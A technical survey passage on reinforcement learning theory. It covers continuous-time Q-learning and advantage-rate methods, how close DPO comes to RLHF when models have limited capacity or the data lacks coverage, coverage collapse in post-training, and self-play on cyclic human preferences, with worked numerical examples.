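Suppose the agent chooses an action every h units of time and holds it until the next choice. It collects reward at a rate r(s, a), and a reward received after time t counts exp(−βt) times as much as an immediate one, where β is the discount rate. The value V(s) of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state. Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a for one step and then follows its policy. Given Q for the best policy, the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q.

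Q-learning estimates this Q from experience. The tabular version stores one number for each pair of state and action. After a step from s to s′, it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards

h r(s, a) + exp(−βh) × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true values with probability 1. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, infinitely many tries of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

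Convergence proofs of this kind typically rely on the discount factor exp(−βh) being below 1, as Zhu (2026) notes in *PhiBE-Q-Learning*. One exact update of the whole table multiplies its largest error by at most this factor. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 at h = 1 and 0.99 at h = 0.01, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 3 updates at the longer step and about 230 at the shorter one. In the limit h → 0, the factor is 1 and the argument no longer shows that the error shrinks.

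### Why the actions' values merge

Slow convergence only adds computing time. Short steps cause a more serious problem when a neural network replaces the table, because the differences between the actions' values become too small for the network to learn.

If the state moves at speed F(s, a), one step takes it to about s + hF(s, a). The action's value is therefore

Q(s, a) ≈ h r(s, a) + (1 − βh)(V(s) + h∇V(s)·F(s, a)) ≈ V(s) + h A(s, a)

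with

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) − βV(s)

A is the advantage rate, the gain per unit of time from taking action a instead of following the policy. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that Q − V shrinks in proportion to h if the state follows an ODE and V is smooth enough. In exact continuous time, Q equals V for every action, so it doesn't show which action is better. Baird described this problem informally in 1994. V still converges to its continuous-time counterpart, so with short steps an agent can evaluate a policy but can't use Q to improve it.

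For example, suppose a cart moves left or right at speed 1, V rises by 0.5 per unit of distance to the right, and the reward does not depend on the direction. The advantage rate of moving right is then 1 higher than that of moving left, so at h = 0.01 the two actions differ in Q by only 0.01. If the network's two Q estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.05, it ranks the actions wrongly 8 percent of the time at h = 0.1, 44 percent at h = 0.01 and 49 percent at h = 0.001.

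More generally, if every estimate of Q is within ε of its true value, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε per step. The agent takes about 1/(βh) steps before discounting makes further losses negligible, so the total loss is at most about 2ε/(βh). If ε stays fixed, this bound goes to infinity as h goes to zero.

### Learning the advantage directly

Tallec and colleagues built on Baird's repair, which learns V and A separately. Their method, Deep Advantage Updating, uses one network for V and another, Ā, for the advantage, and combines them as

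Q(s, a) = V(s) + h(Ā(s, a) − Ā(s, π(s)))

where π(s) is the policy's own action. Without the subtraction, the program could add any number to A and subtract h times that number from V without changing Q. An error of size ε in A now changes Q by only hε. The loss per step is at most 2hε and the total loss at most about 2ε/β, whatever the value of h.

Tallec and colleagues also prove that, with their update rule, the learning rate has to be proportional to the time step h. If it shrinks faster than h, the parameters stay at their starting values in the limit as h goes to zero, and if it shrinks more slowly, they can diverge in an arbitrarily short time.

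The usual way of exploring, taking a random action in a fixed fraction of steps, also stops working as the time step h shrinks, because the random choices average out. A cart that moves at speed 1 and picks left or right at random at each step typically ends up about √h from its starting point after one unit of time, or 0.1 at h = 0.01, so it rarely finds anything new. Deep Advantage Updating instead adds noise that keeps pushing in one direction for a period of physical time, however short the steps are.

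The experiments compared the method with DDPG, a form of deep Q-learning for continuous actions, on four simulated tasks and with ordinary deep Q-learning on a fifth. The results are averages over five runs.

| Task | Range of h | Standard method as h shrinks | Deep Advantage Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 to 0.0005 | DDPG became more variable | robust |
| Two-legged walker | 0.01 to 0.001 | DDPG varied with h | robust |
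| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.05 to 0.002 | DDPG got worse | robust |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 0.05 to 0.002 | DDPG got worse | not clearly robust |
| Cartpole | 0.01 to 0.0005 | deep Q-learning, too noisy to judge | too noisy to judge |

Only Cartpole tested ordinary deep Q-learning, so the evidence is mainly about DDPG. On Half-Cheetah, the robot can get stuck walking on its head or back. Tallec and colleagues suggest that this creates jumps in the value function, which their theorems exclude. Their program also kept the latest million transitions in memory at every step size h. A million transitions cover 10,000 units of simulated time at h = 0.01 but only 500 at h = 0.0005, so part of the algorithm still depended on h.

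### Later continuous-time methods

Jia and Zhou extended the advantage rate to SDEs in 2023. They learn V and A together from the condition that, along any observed path, the quantity

exp(−βt)V(X(t)) + ∫ exp(−βs)(r − A) ds

is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. If the learned A is too low for some action, this quantity tends to rise while the agent takes that action, and the program can correct A. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) uses a similar condition for policies that don't randomize, which avoids costly averages over all actions. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) also builds its method on the advantage rate.

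Zhu avoids learning two functions by redefining Q. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* that the new function equals V + A/β, with a fixed time 1/β in place of the step size h. In the cart example with β = 1, the gap between the actions' values is 1 at every h. The program learns this function from observed state changes divided by h, without fitting a separate model of the dynamics.

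### How close the discrete optimum is to the continuous one

Even an agent that solves the discrete problem exactly may have the wrong policy for the continuous-time problem. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, bound this error for rewards that include a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The bonus makes the best policy a random one that favors better actions smoothly. When the optimal policy for steps of length h runs in continuous time, its value falls short of the continuous-time optimum by at most

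C λ^(−m) h |ln h|

Here m is the number of components in an action and C is a constant that does not depend on h or λ. Reducing h tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, makes this bound only about 6.7 times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the state follows an SDE whose noise acts in every direction and does not depend on the action. The drift, noise strength and reward must be bounded and Lipschitz, and the drift and noise strength must also have smooth derivatives. The actions must come from a bounded set, such as a cube. The discount rate β must also be large. If the noise strength is constant and the slope of the drift reaches 5, β must be at least 11. A reward one unit of time away then counts about 0.00002 times as much as an immediate one, so the theorem does not cover agents that plan far ahead in such a system.

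The logarithm comes from the time just after the start, when the agent's state is still nearly certain. During each step, the agent keeps using an action chosen for the state at the beginning of the step. The error from this is at most proportional to h times the change in the state's probability distribution during the step. The distribution starts as a single point and spreads to a width of about √t by time t, so it changes quickly at first. In step number i it changes by a fraction of about 1/i, so the error is about h/i. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over the 1/h steps in the first unit of time gives about |ln h|, so the errors add up to about h|ln h|. Later the distribution changes by only about h per step, and discounting keeps the sum of those errors proportional to h.

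The proof follows distributions because individual paths can differ greatly between the discrete and continuous versions of a policy. Pham and colleagues give an example without noise, in which the agent moves right at speed 1 where cos(2πx/h) is positive and left where it is negative. A program with step size h that starts at zero checks its position only at multiples of h, where the cosine is 1, so it moves right forever. In continuous time the agent reaches h/4 and stays there, because the policy moves it right just below that point and left just above it, although Pham and colleagues describe this path as oscillating. The reward in this example contains ripples of width h, and the policy's values in discrete and continuous time hardly differ even though the paths do.

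The entropy bonus reduces ordinary reward by up to about λ|ln λ|. A smaller λ reduces this loss but concentrates the policy on a narrower range of actions, which increases the factor λ^(−m). Setting λ = h^(1/(m+1)) best balances the two effects and gives a total error of order h^(1/(m+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. With one action component, halving the bound requires steps four times smaller. With six, as for a robot arm with six joints, it requires steps 128 times smaller. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is the best rate regularized methods can achieve, but an upper bound can't establish that.

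The theorem also assumes exact Q values. The optimal discrete policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/(λh)), so it divides any error in Q by λh. At λ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the true gap of 0.01 in the cart example becomes a difference of 10 in the exponent, which makes the better action about 22,000 times as likely. A network error of 0.05 changes that difference by 50, enough to make the worse action almost certain.

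### Choosing the step size

With ordinary Q-learning, discretization error falls as the time step h shrinks, but the harm from approximation error rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the discretization error is h and the harm from approximation error is 2ε/h, where ε = 0.0005 is the network's approximation error. The total is 0.11 at h = 0.1, falls to 0.063 at h = 0.032, and rises again to 0.11 at h = 0.01 and 1.0 at h = 0.001. The best step size and the smallest total are both proportional to √ε, so halving the smallest total requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

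Learning the advantage rate removes this tradeoff for approximation error but not for sampling error. If the cart's position also has Brownian noise of strength 1, the value of its next state has a standard deviation of about 0.5√h, while the gap between the actions is h. Estimating the gap with a standard error of half its size takes about 200 samples of each action at h = 0.01 and about 2,000 at h = 0.001. Dividing by h doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise as much as the gap.

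Even evaluating a fixed policy has a best step size if the amount of data is fixed. Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, derive the exact error for simple linear systems. For instance, let the state be Brownian motion from zero and the cost be its square, added up over one unit of time. The true expected cost is 0.5. Their formula gives these typical errors for 10,000 measurements:

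| h | Measurements per run | Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 400 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.18 |

When the total number of measurements is fixed, very short time steps allow only a few runs, so the average over those runs is unreliable. The best step length h is proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of measurements, so it halves when there is eight times as much data.

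Yao and colleagues prove a bound for the whole process of learning a policy from n recorded transitions. Discretization error is proportional to h, and the sampling error in Q is proportional to 1/√(nh), up to logarithms. Even when the average error in Q is small, Q can greatly overestimate the value of a rarely tried action, which the policy then chooses. The bound on the policy's loss therefore improves much more slowly than the error in Q. With four state variables, one action component and data that covers all actions evenly, the sampling part of the loss shrinks like (nh)^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. The theorem also requires a large discount rate and policies that vary smoothly rather than switch abruptly between actions.

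In an experiment with a known optimal value of 2, the method worked best at a step size of h = 0.3 among those tested with 10,000 transitions. With 2,000 transitions and h = 0.0001, the learned policy fell short of the optimum by 0.817 on average, while a policy that considers only immediate reward falls short by 0.011. On a linear control problem with two million transitions, the best step size was about 0.065, and a standard discrete-time method had a larger error at every step size tested.

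The reformulated method can still do worse at the step size of the training data. Yao and colleagues trained both methods to balance a pole on a cart, using recorded actions that each lasted 0.1215 seconds. When the controller acted at that same interval, the standard method kept the pole up for an average of 5.4 seconds and the reformulated method for 1.2. When the controller acted a hundred times as often, the standard method kept it up for 3.2 seconds and the reformulated method for 8.9, out of a possible 12.15. The standard method had learned a policy for one step size, much like the fine-tuned diffusion model that lost most of its gain when its number of sampling steps changed.

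## Preference training when the model cannot represent every policy

Direct preference optimization is a popular way to train language models on human preferences. The theorem behind it, which does not involve time steps, assumes that the model can represent every distribution over responses and learns from unlimited comparisons, but no real model meets either condition.

### From two training stages to one

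Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a single reward r(y) for each response y explains all choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better response 73 percent of the time. In the second stage, the language model, or policy π, generates responses and learns to maximize the same KL-regularized objective as in diffusion fine-tuning. This objective is the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the base model and β sets the penalty's strength. This stage takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating new responses.

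Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation starts from the objective's optimum, the reward-tilted distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model then needs only the policy:

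P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)))

DPO puts the trainable policy in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The capacity assumption is needed to use the formula for π*, because π* is the best of all distributions and a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. If the network can't represent π*, the best policy it can represent does not satisfy the formula, so the reward can't be recovered from that policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyze what DPO does in that case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

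### How comparison frequencies decide the result

Every policy implies a reward for each response, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With unlimited data, DPO picks the policy that minimizes

sum over pairs of n(y, y′) × KL(true choice probabilities‖implied choice probabilities)

where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared that pair. If some policy implies the true reward, up to a constant, this sum is zero for that policy whatever the counts are. Otherwise no policy fits every pair, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits best.

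An example adapted from Gopalan and colleagues has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0 and equal probability under the base model. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The implied rewards are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, and no θ makes them match the true rewards. The cases in the table all use β = 1 and unlimited data, and differ only in how often people compare each pair.

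| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A with B | −0.49 | 19% | 50% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A with C | 0.60 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the two rows with 90 percent, the other two pairs each get 5 percent of the comparisons. People prefer A to C, and the policy can match that only by raising θ, which also makes B rarer. Once comparisons of A with C exceed about 65 percent of the total, with the rest split equally, the policy favors A over B, even though B is better and every recorded choice is sound. The average reward then falls below that of the base model. Exact RLHF can't do worse than the base model in this way, because it can always stay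 there.

The repair, AuxDPO, uses the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. When β is large, the RLHF optimum stays close to the base model and depends on the reward r only through the average of r(y)∇log π_ref(y) under the base model. AuxDPO adds a free parameter δ(y) to the implied reward of each response and requires the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) under the base model to be zero, so that δ doesn't affect the RLHF optimum. δ can then account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express.

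In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so δ must be the same for A and B. The true rewards equal −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) plus (1.5, 1.5, 0). This gives θ = −0.5/β for any frequencies, provided the comparisons link all three responses. At β = 10, θ is −0.050, close to the exact RLHF optimum of −0.053. At β = 1, it is −0.5, half the correct shift.

Gopalan and colleagues trained three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. Before training, the largest model correctly answered 25.4 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Training it on a general preference dataset raised this to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO.

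It is unclear whether the theory explains these gains. The program has one δ per response in the dataset, and far fewer responses than parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, which is likely with so many parameters, only δ = 0 meets the requirement exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The program enforces the requirement only through a penalty, so δ can be nonzero, but the theorem does not cover that case.

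### Which method suffers from which limit

The reward model in RLHF can also be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization, scoring each final policy by the KL-regularized objective with the true reward.

| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class too small |
|---|---|---|
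| Reward class contains the true reward | equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward class too small | DPO at least as good | either can win |

If both classes are too small and can express the same rewards, the two methods reach the same policy. In the example above, a reward model limited to the form (a, −a, 0) would also learn a = 0.60 from the data dominated by A and C, and RLHF would then favor A too. RLHF's advantage there therefore depends on a better reward model.

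Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely than the reward model class to be too small. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a DPO policy chooses one token at a time, so at each token it has to account for the rewards of all the ways the base model might continue. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), freezing half of the policy's layers gave RLHF the advantage over online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. Weakening the reward model gave online DPO the advantage.

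DPO can also provably need more data than a reward model, even when the reward and policy classes are both large enough. If the reward depends on only k of d features, then from n comparisons a reward model can reach an error of about k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the DPO rate is about 14 times larger. But the reward model's rate requires an estimator that is generally too slow to compute. The practical estimator has an upper error bound of √(k log(d)/n). DPO's lower bound holds only when n is about d² or more, and d/n is then smaller than that upper bound. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a reward model trained with the practical estimator has a lower error than DPO.

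### When the two objectives coincide

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute the problem to the base model instead. They state that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the base model strongly favors the rejected response. If the base model makes the rejected response 50 times as likely as the preferred one, the reward gap is 1 and β = 1, then RLHF only reduces the ratio to about 18. DPO keeps lowering the ratio without limit, because its loss on a labeled pair always falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

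However, the loss behaves this way because each pair has only one label. If many people compare the same pair, 27 percent choose the worse response, and the DPO loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF ratio of 18. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the RLHF optimum favors. With one label per pair, DPO overshoots even when their condition holds. So the condition determines whether RLHF favors the response that people prefer, and the two methods diverge because the data are finite.

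The condition failed for 45.5 percent of the pairs measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at β = 0.1. The reward changed the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 0.20 on average, while the base model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. Much of that spread may come from length, since every extra token makes a response less probable. A model can easily give a long, good answer a lower probability than a short, bad one without being misaligned.

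Constrained Preference Optimization, a proposed repair, requires a larger margin for the preferred response. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 32.6 percent of comparisons, while DPO won 28.9 percent. The difference was larger when the base model was first trained on rejected responses. In that setting, the new method won 21 to 23 percent of comparisons on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and DPO won 15 to 17 percent. The extra margin is designed to move the policy away from the RLHF optimum, so the method improves on the original objective but does not restore its guarantee.

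### Responses missing from the data

With finite data, DPO can promote a response that nobody has evaluated. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with responses a, b and c, which the base model produces 45, 45 and 10 percent of the time. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. The loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so every policy that never produces b is optimal, including one that produces c half the time. The loss does not penalize that policy even if c is the worst response.

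Researchers measure this risk with a coverage coefficient C, the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses and over the policies that training might return. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) bound the loss from incomplete coverage. Let ε be the average squared error of DPO's implied reward on responses from the base model. Their proof gives

(objective at the optimum) − (objective after DPO) ≤ C√(2ε)

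The policy may produce a response up to C times as often as the base model does, so errors that are rare in the data can count up to C times as much. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.14 for C = 10 and 1.4 for C = 100. The bound of 1.4 is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

C is extremely large when the policy is unrestricted. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so the base model must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. An unrestricted policy could put all its probability on that text.

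RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because it computes its KL penalty on samples from the policy it is training, so the penalty rises if the policy starts to produce responses that the base model rarely gives. DPO computes its penalty only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the base model, so only policies within that distance need coverage. For the exact RLHF optimum, the tilting formula also limits the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to at most exp(2R/β). With R = 1, this limit is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

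DPO does not limit the trained policy's KL divergence from the base model. In the paper's counterexample, the base model produces only two of three possible responses, and DPO's implied reward is too low by √ε on both. Their probabilities then sum to exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the third response makes up 9.5 percent of all outputs, even though the reward error on the data is tiny. Because the base model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite.

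Liu and colleagues propose one of two repairs for the missing penalty. They add a term that rewards the policy for imitating responses that the data covers well, such as the preferred ones. In their example, this puts all the probability on a. They bound the lost reward by a constant times C²/√N for N comparisons, and their C concerns only the policy we want to match, not every policy training might return. The bound applies to a theoretical version of the algorithm.

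Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss but measure the KL penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, which need no labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. But the method requires generating text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses can help more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each batch is large enough, every round of DPO produces a policy with better coverage of the target, which makes the next batch more informative. Reaching an error of ε then takes about C ln(1/ε) comparisons in total, where C here is a coverage measure based on the policy's features. Methods that use only the base model's responses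 need about C/ε². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 4.6C comparisons against 10,000C. The theorem assumes that a policy linear in known features can represent the target exactly, so it does not cover models that cannot represent the target.

### Coverage that collapses during training

Training on the policy's own samples can also destroy coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, which repeatedly moves the policy along the gradient of the average reward. The widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO build on REINFORCE. The paper measures coverage by the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, so lower is better.

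A small example shows how coverage can fall. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.99 and 0, and the base model gives them probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The policy stores one score per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. The gradient changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The second response is four times as common as the first, so its score grows faster. With exact gradients and very small steps, the probability of the optimal response falls from 17 percent to about 3.5 percent, so the expected number of draws needed to produce it grows from 6 to about 28. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.99. The probability of the optimal response then recovers slowly, because its score grows in proportion to that small probability.

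The theorem shows that much worse cases exist. For every target error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt in which the base model needs at most 6 draws on average to find an optimal response, but at some point during training the policy needs about exp(c/√ε), for some constant c. The number of training steps is at least proportional to this number of draws. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the exponent 10 times larger. By contrast, if the base model finds an optimal response in one draw out of six, 26 draws have a 99 percent chance of including one.

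This collapse occurs even though the policy class can represent every distribution and the gradients are exact. It occurs at every learning rate up to 1/5, so smaller steps don't prevent it. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it either, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after coverage has collapsed.

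The fix is to penalize distance from the most recent policy instead, and to update this reference repeatedly. If training solves each round's problem exactly, the policy after t rounds is the base model tilted by tη times the reward, where 1/η is the strength of the penalty. This tilting never makes an optimal response less likely. If training solves the problems only approximately, the theorem of Huang and colleagues requires each solution to be very accurate. With a base coverage of 6 and 100 rounds, the KL error must be below 0.00000005 in every round, and the theorem then guarantees that coverage stays within a factor of two of the base model's on about 79 percent of prompts. They also prove that if the policy's scores and the reward are both linear in known features, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can meet this kind of requirement in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³, up to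 logarithmic factors.

These results assume that the reward is correct. With a base coverage of 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, after which the ideal policy is the base model tilted by 249 times the reward. If a learned reward is wrong about some rare response, that tilt greatly magnifies the error. A fixed reference limits this damage, as in the bound for RLHF, so a developer who resets the reference gives up that protection so that the policy can still reach optimal responses.

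### How well DPO works in practice

DPO usually improves models despite these theorems. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, it raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.2 to 24.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 19.2 to 28.9 percent on Arena-Hard. Song and colleagues also found a gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 25.3 to 30.9 percent, although they trained only the last four layers. But their model's score on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, fell from 8.10 to 7.75, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 74.9 to 73.6 percent.

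Whether DPO or RLHF performs better depends on the quality of the reward model, as the theory predicts. Shi and colleagues cite the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat PPO with what they consider a weak reward model, and two 2024 studies in which RLHF did better with a good or perfect reward. These studies used different models and data, so they support the general pattern but do not measure the size of the effect.

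Limited capacity can even help DPO. Song and colleagues describe a policy whose three responses share features, so that the score of the second is always the average of the other two. Suppose the base model gives all three equal probability, β = 1, and people compare only the second and third responses, with the second having a reward 1 higher than the third. DPO then raises the probability of the first response, which nobody compared, from 33 to 67 percent and lowers the other two. If the true reward has the same structure, the first response is the best. The DPO loss would not favor it if the policy could represent every distribution.

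Most of this practical evidence consists of win rates and average scores. These show that DPO's typical outputs tend to improve, which is consistent with the counterexamples. They provide little information about rare responses outside the data, where DPO's guarantee is weakest. A model that gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand conversations would score almost the same on these benchmarks as one that never does.

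## Self-play on human preferences

The single reward that RLHF and DPO assume can't describe a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and another C to A. Groups can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to all three pairs with equal weight gives every response the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

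### An equilibrium instead of a reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Two policies play a game in which each answers the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, even if preferences are cyclic. In the example, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose to C in two-thirds of comparisons.

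Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three groups each have one firm preference, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 percent of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses with those probabilities. Maximizing a fitted reward puts all the probability on one response, which loses to another response 65 percent of the time, and a small change in the groups' sizes can change which response is chosen. However, this comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty, which would keep the policy close to the base model because the three rewards are almost equal.

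The equilibrium guarantee depends on how many people prefer an answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. An answer that 51 percent of people slightly prefer therefore beats one that would spare the other 49 percent serious harm.

### Circling the equilibrium

Self-play trains a policy by improving it against a copy of itself. The simplest game that shows the difficulty has one player choosing a number x to minimize xy and another choosing y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients in continuous time, then

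x′ = −y and y′ = x

The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. An Euler step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², just as it does the energy of a weight on a spring. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, and the distance grows about 145-fold after 1,000 steps. With h = 0.01, the distance grows only 1.65-fold over the same 100 units of time, but it still grows without limit.

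Policies behave similarly. In the replicator dynamics, a standard continuous-time model of learning in games, self-play changes the policy π according to

d/dt log π(y) = P(y ≻ π) − 1/2

Here P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of response y against the current policy. If the equilibrium π* gives every response a positive probability, it wins exactly half the time against any policy. Averaging the right-hand side over responses from π* then gives zero, so KL(π*‖π) stays constant. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) proves this conservation law for a general class of zero-sum games with any number of players.

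The discrete version, multiplicative weights, multiplies each response's probability by exp(h × its win rate) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling raises KL(π*‖π) at each step by about h²/2 times the variance of the win rates. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that the policies therefore move away from such an equilibrium. In the cyclic example, a policy close to the equilibrium gets ten times further away in about 500 steps with h = 1 and about 8,000 with h = 0.25.

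Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that this drift sends the smallest probability toward zero for any constant step size h up to 1/4, whereas the continuous dynamics keep every probability above a fixed positive level. Which probability is smallest may change over time. If the equilibrium is unique and h is small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall almost to zero and recover, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

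### Why the average converges and the last policy does not

Adding up the replicator equation from time 0 to time T gives

log π_T(y) − log π_0(y) = T × (P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2)

where π̄ is the average of all the policies along the way. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the win rate of y against π̄ is at most 1/2 + ln(1/π_0(y))/T. As T grows, the average approaches an equilibrium even though the policy itself keeps circling. For multiplicative weights, T is h times the number of steps, and discretization adds at most h/8 to the bound. With three responses that start equally likely, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 ensure that no response beats the average more than 52.3 percent of the time.

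This argument depends on probabilities being bounded. In the game xy, Euler steps can carry x and y arbitrarily far from the equilibrium, so averaging doesn't help. If play starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the average over the first 1,000 steps is at distance 1.44.

Developers normally deploy the last policy, so a guarantee about the average policy does not cover what they deploy. To deploy the average, they would have to keep every intermediate policy and pick one at random for each answer. A thousand copies of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Averaging the parameters instead produces a single network, but its output distribution is generally not the average of the policies' output distributions.

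### Three ways to make the last policy converge

The game xy shows how the main repairs work. The table gives the distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps of size h = 0.1, starting from distance 1.

| Update | Factor for x² + y² at each step | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 + h² | 145 |
| Euler with penalty β = 0.01 | (1 − hβ)² + h² | 54 |
| Euler with penalty β = 0.1 | (1 − hβ)² + h² | 0.007 |
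| Extragradient | 1 − h² + h⁴ | 0.007 |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 + h²) | 0.007 |

Regularization adds a penalty of strength β that pulls each player towards a reference point, here zero, so the continuous-time path spirals inwards. Euler steps also spiral inwards only if the step size h is below 2β/(1 + β²), so a weak penalty requires small steps.

In preference training, the KL penalty towards the base model plays this role, but it also moves the equilibrium. Another policy π can beat the regularized equilibrium with probability up to 1/2 + β KL(π‖π_ref). With β = 0.01, if the base model assigns an answer a probability of one in a million, a policy that always gives that answer could win up to 64 percent of the time. If the probability is below about 10⁻²², as it is for most long texts, the bound does not rule out the policy winning every time.

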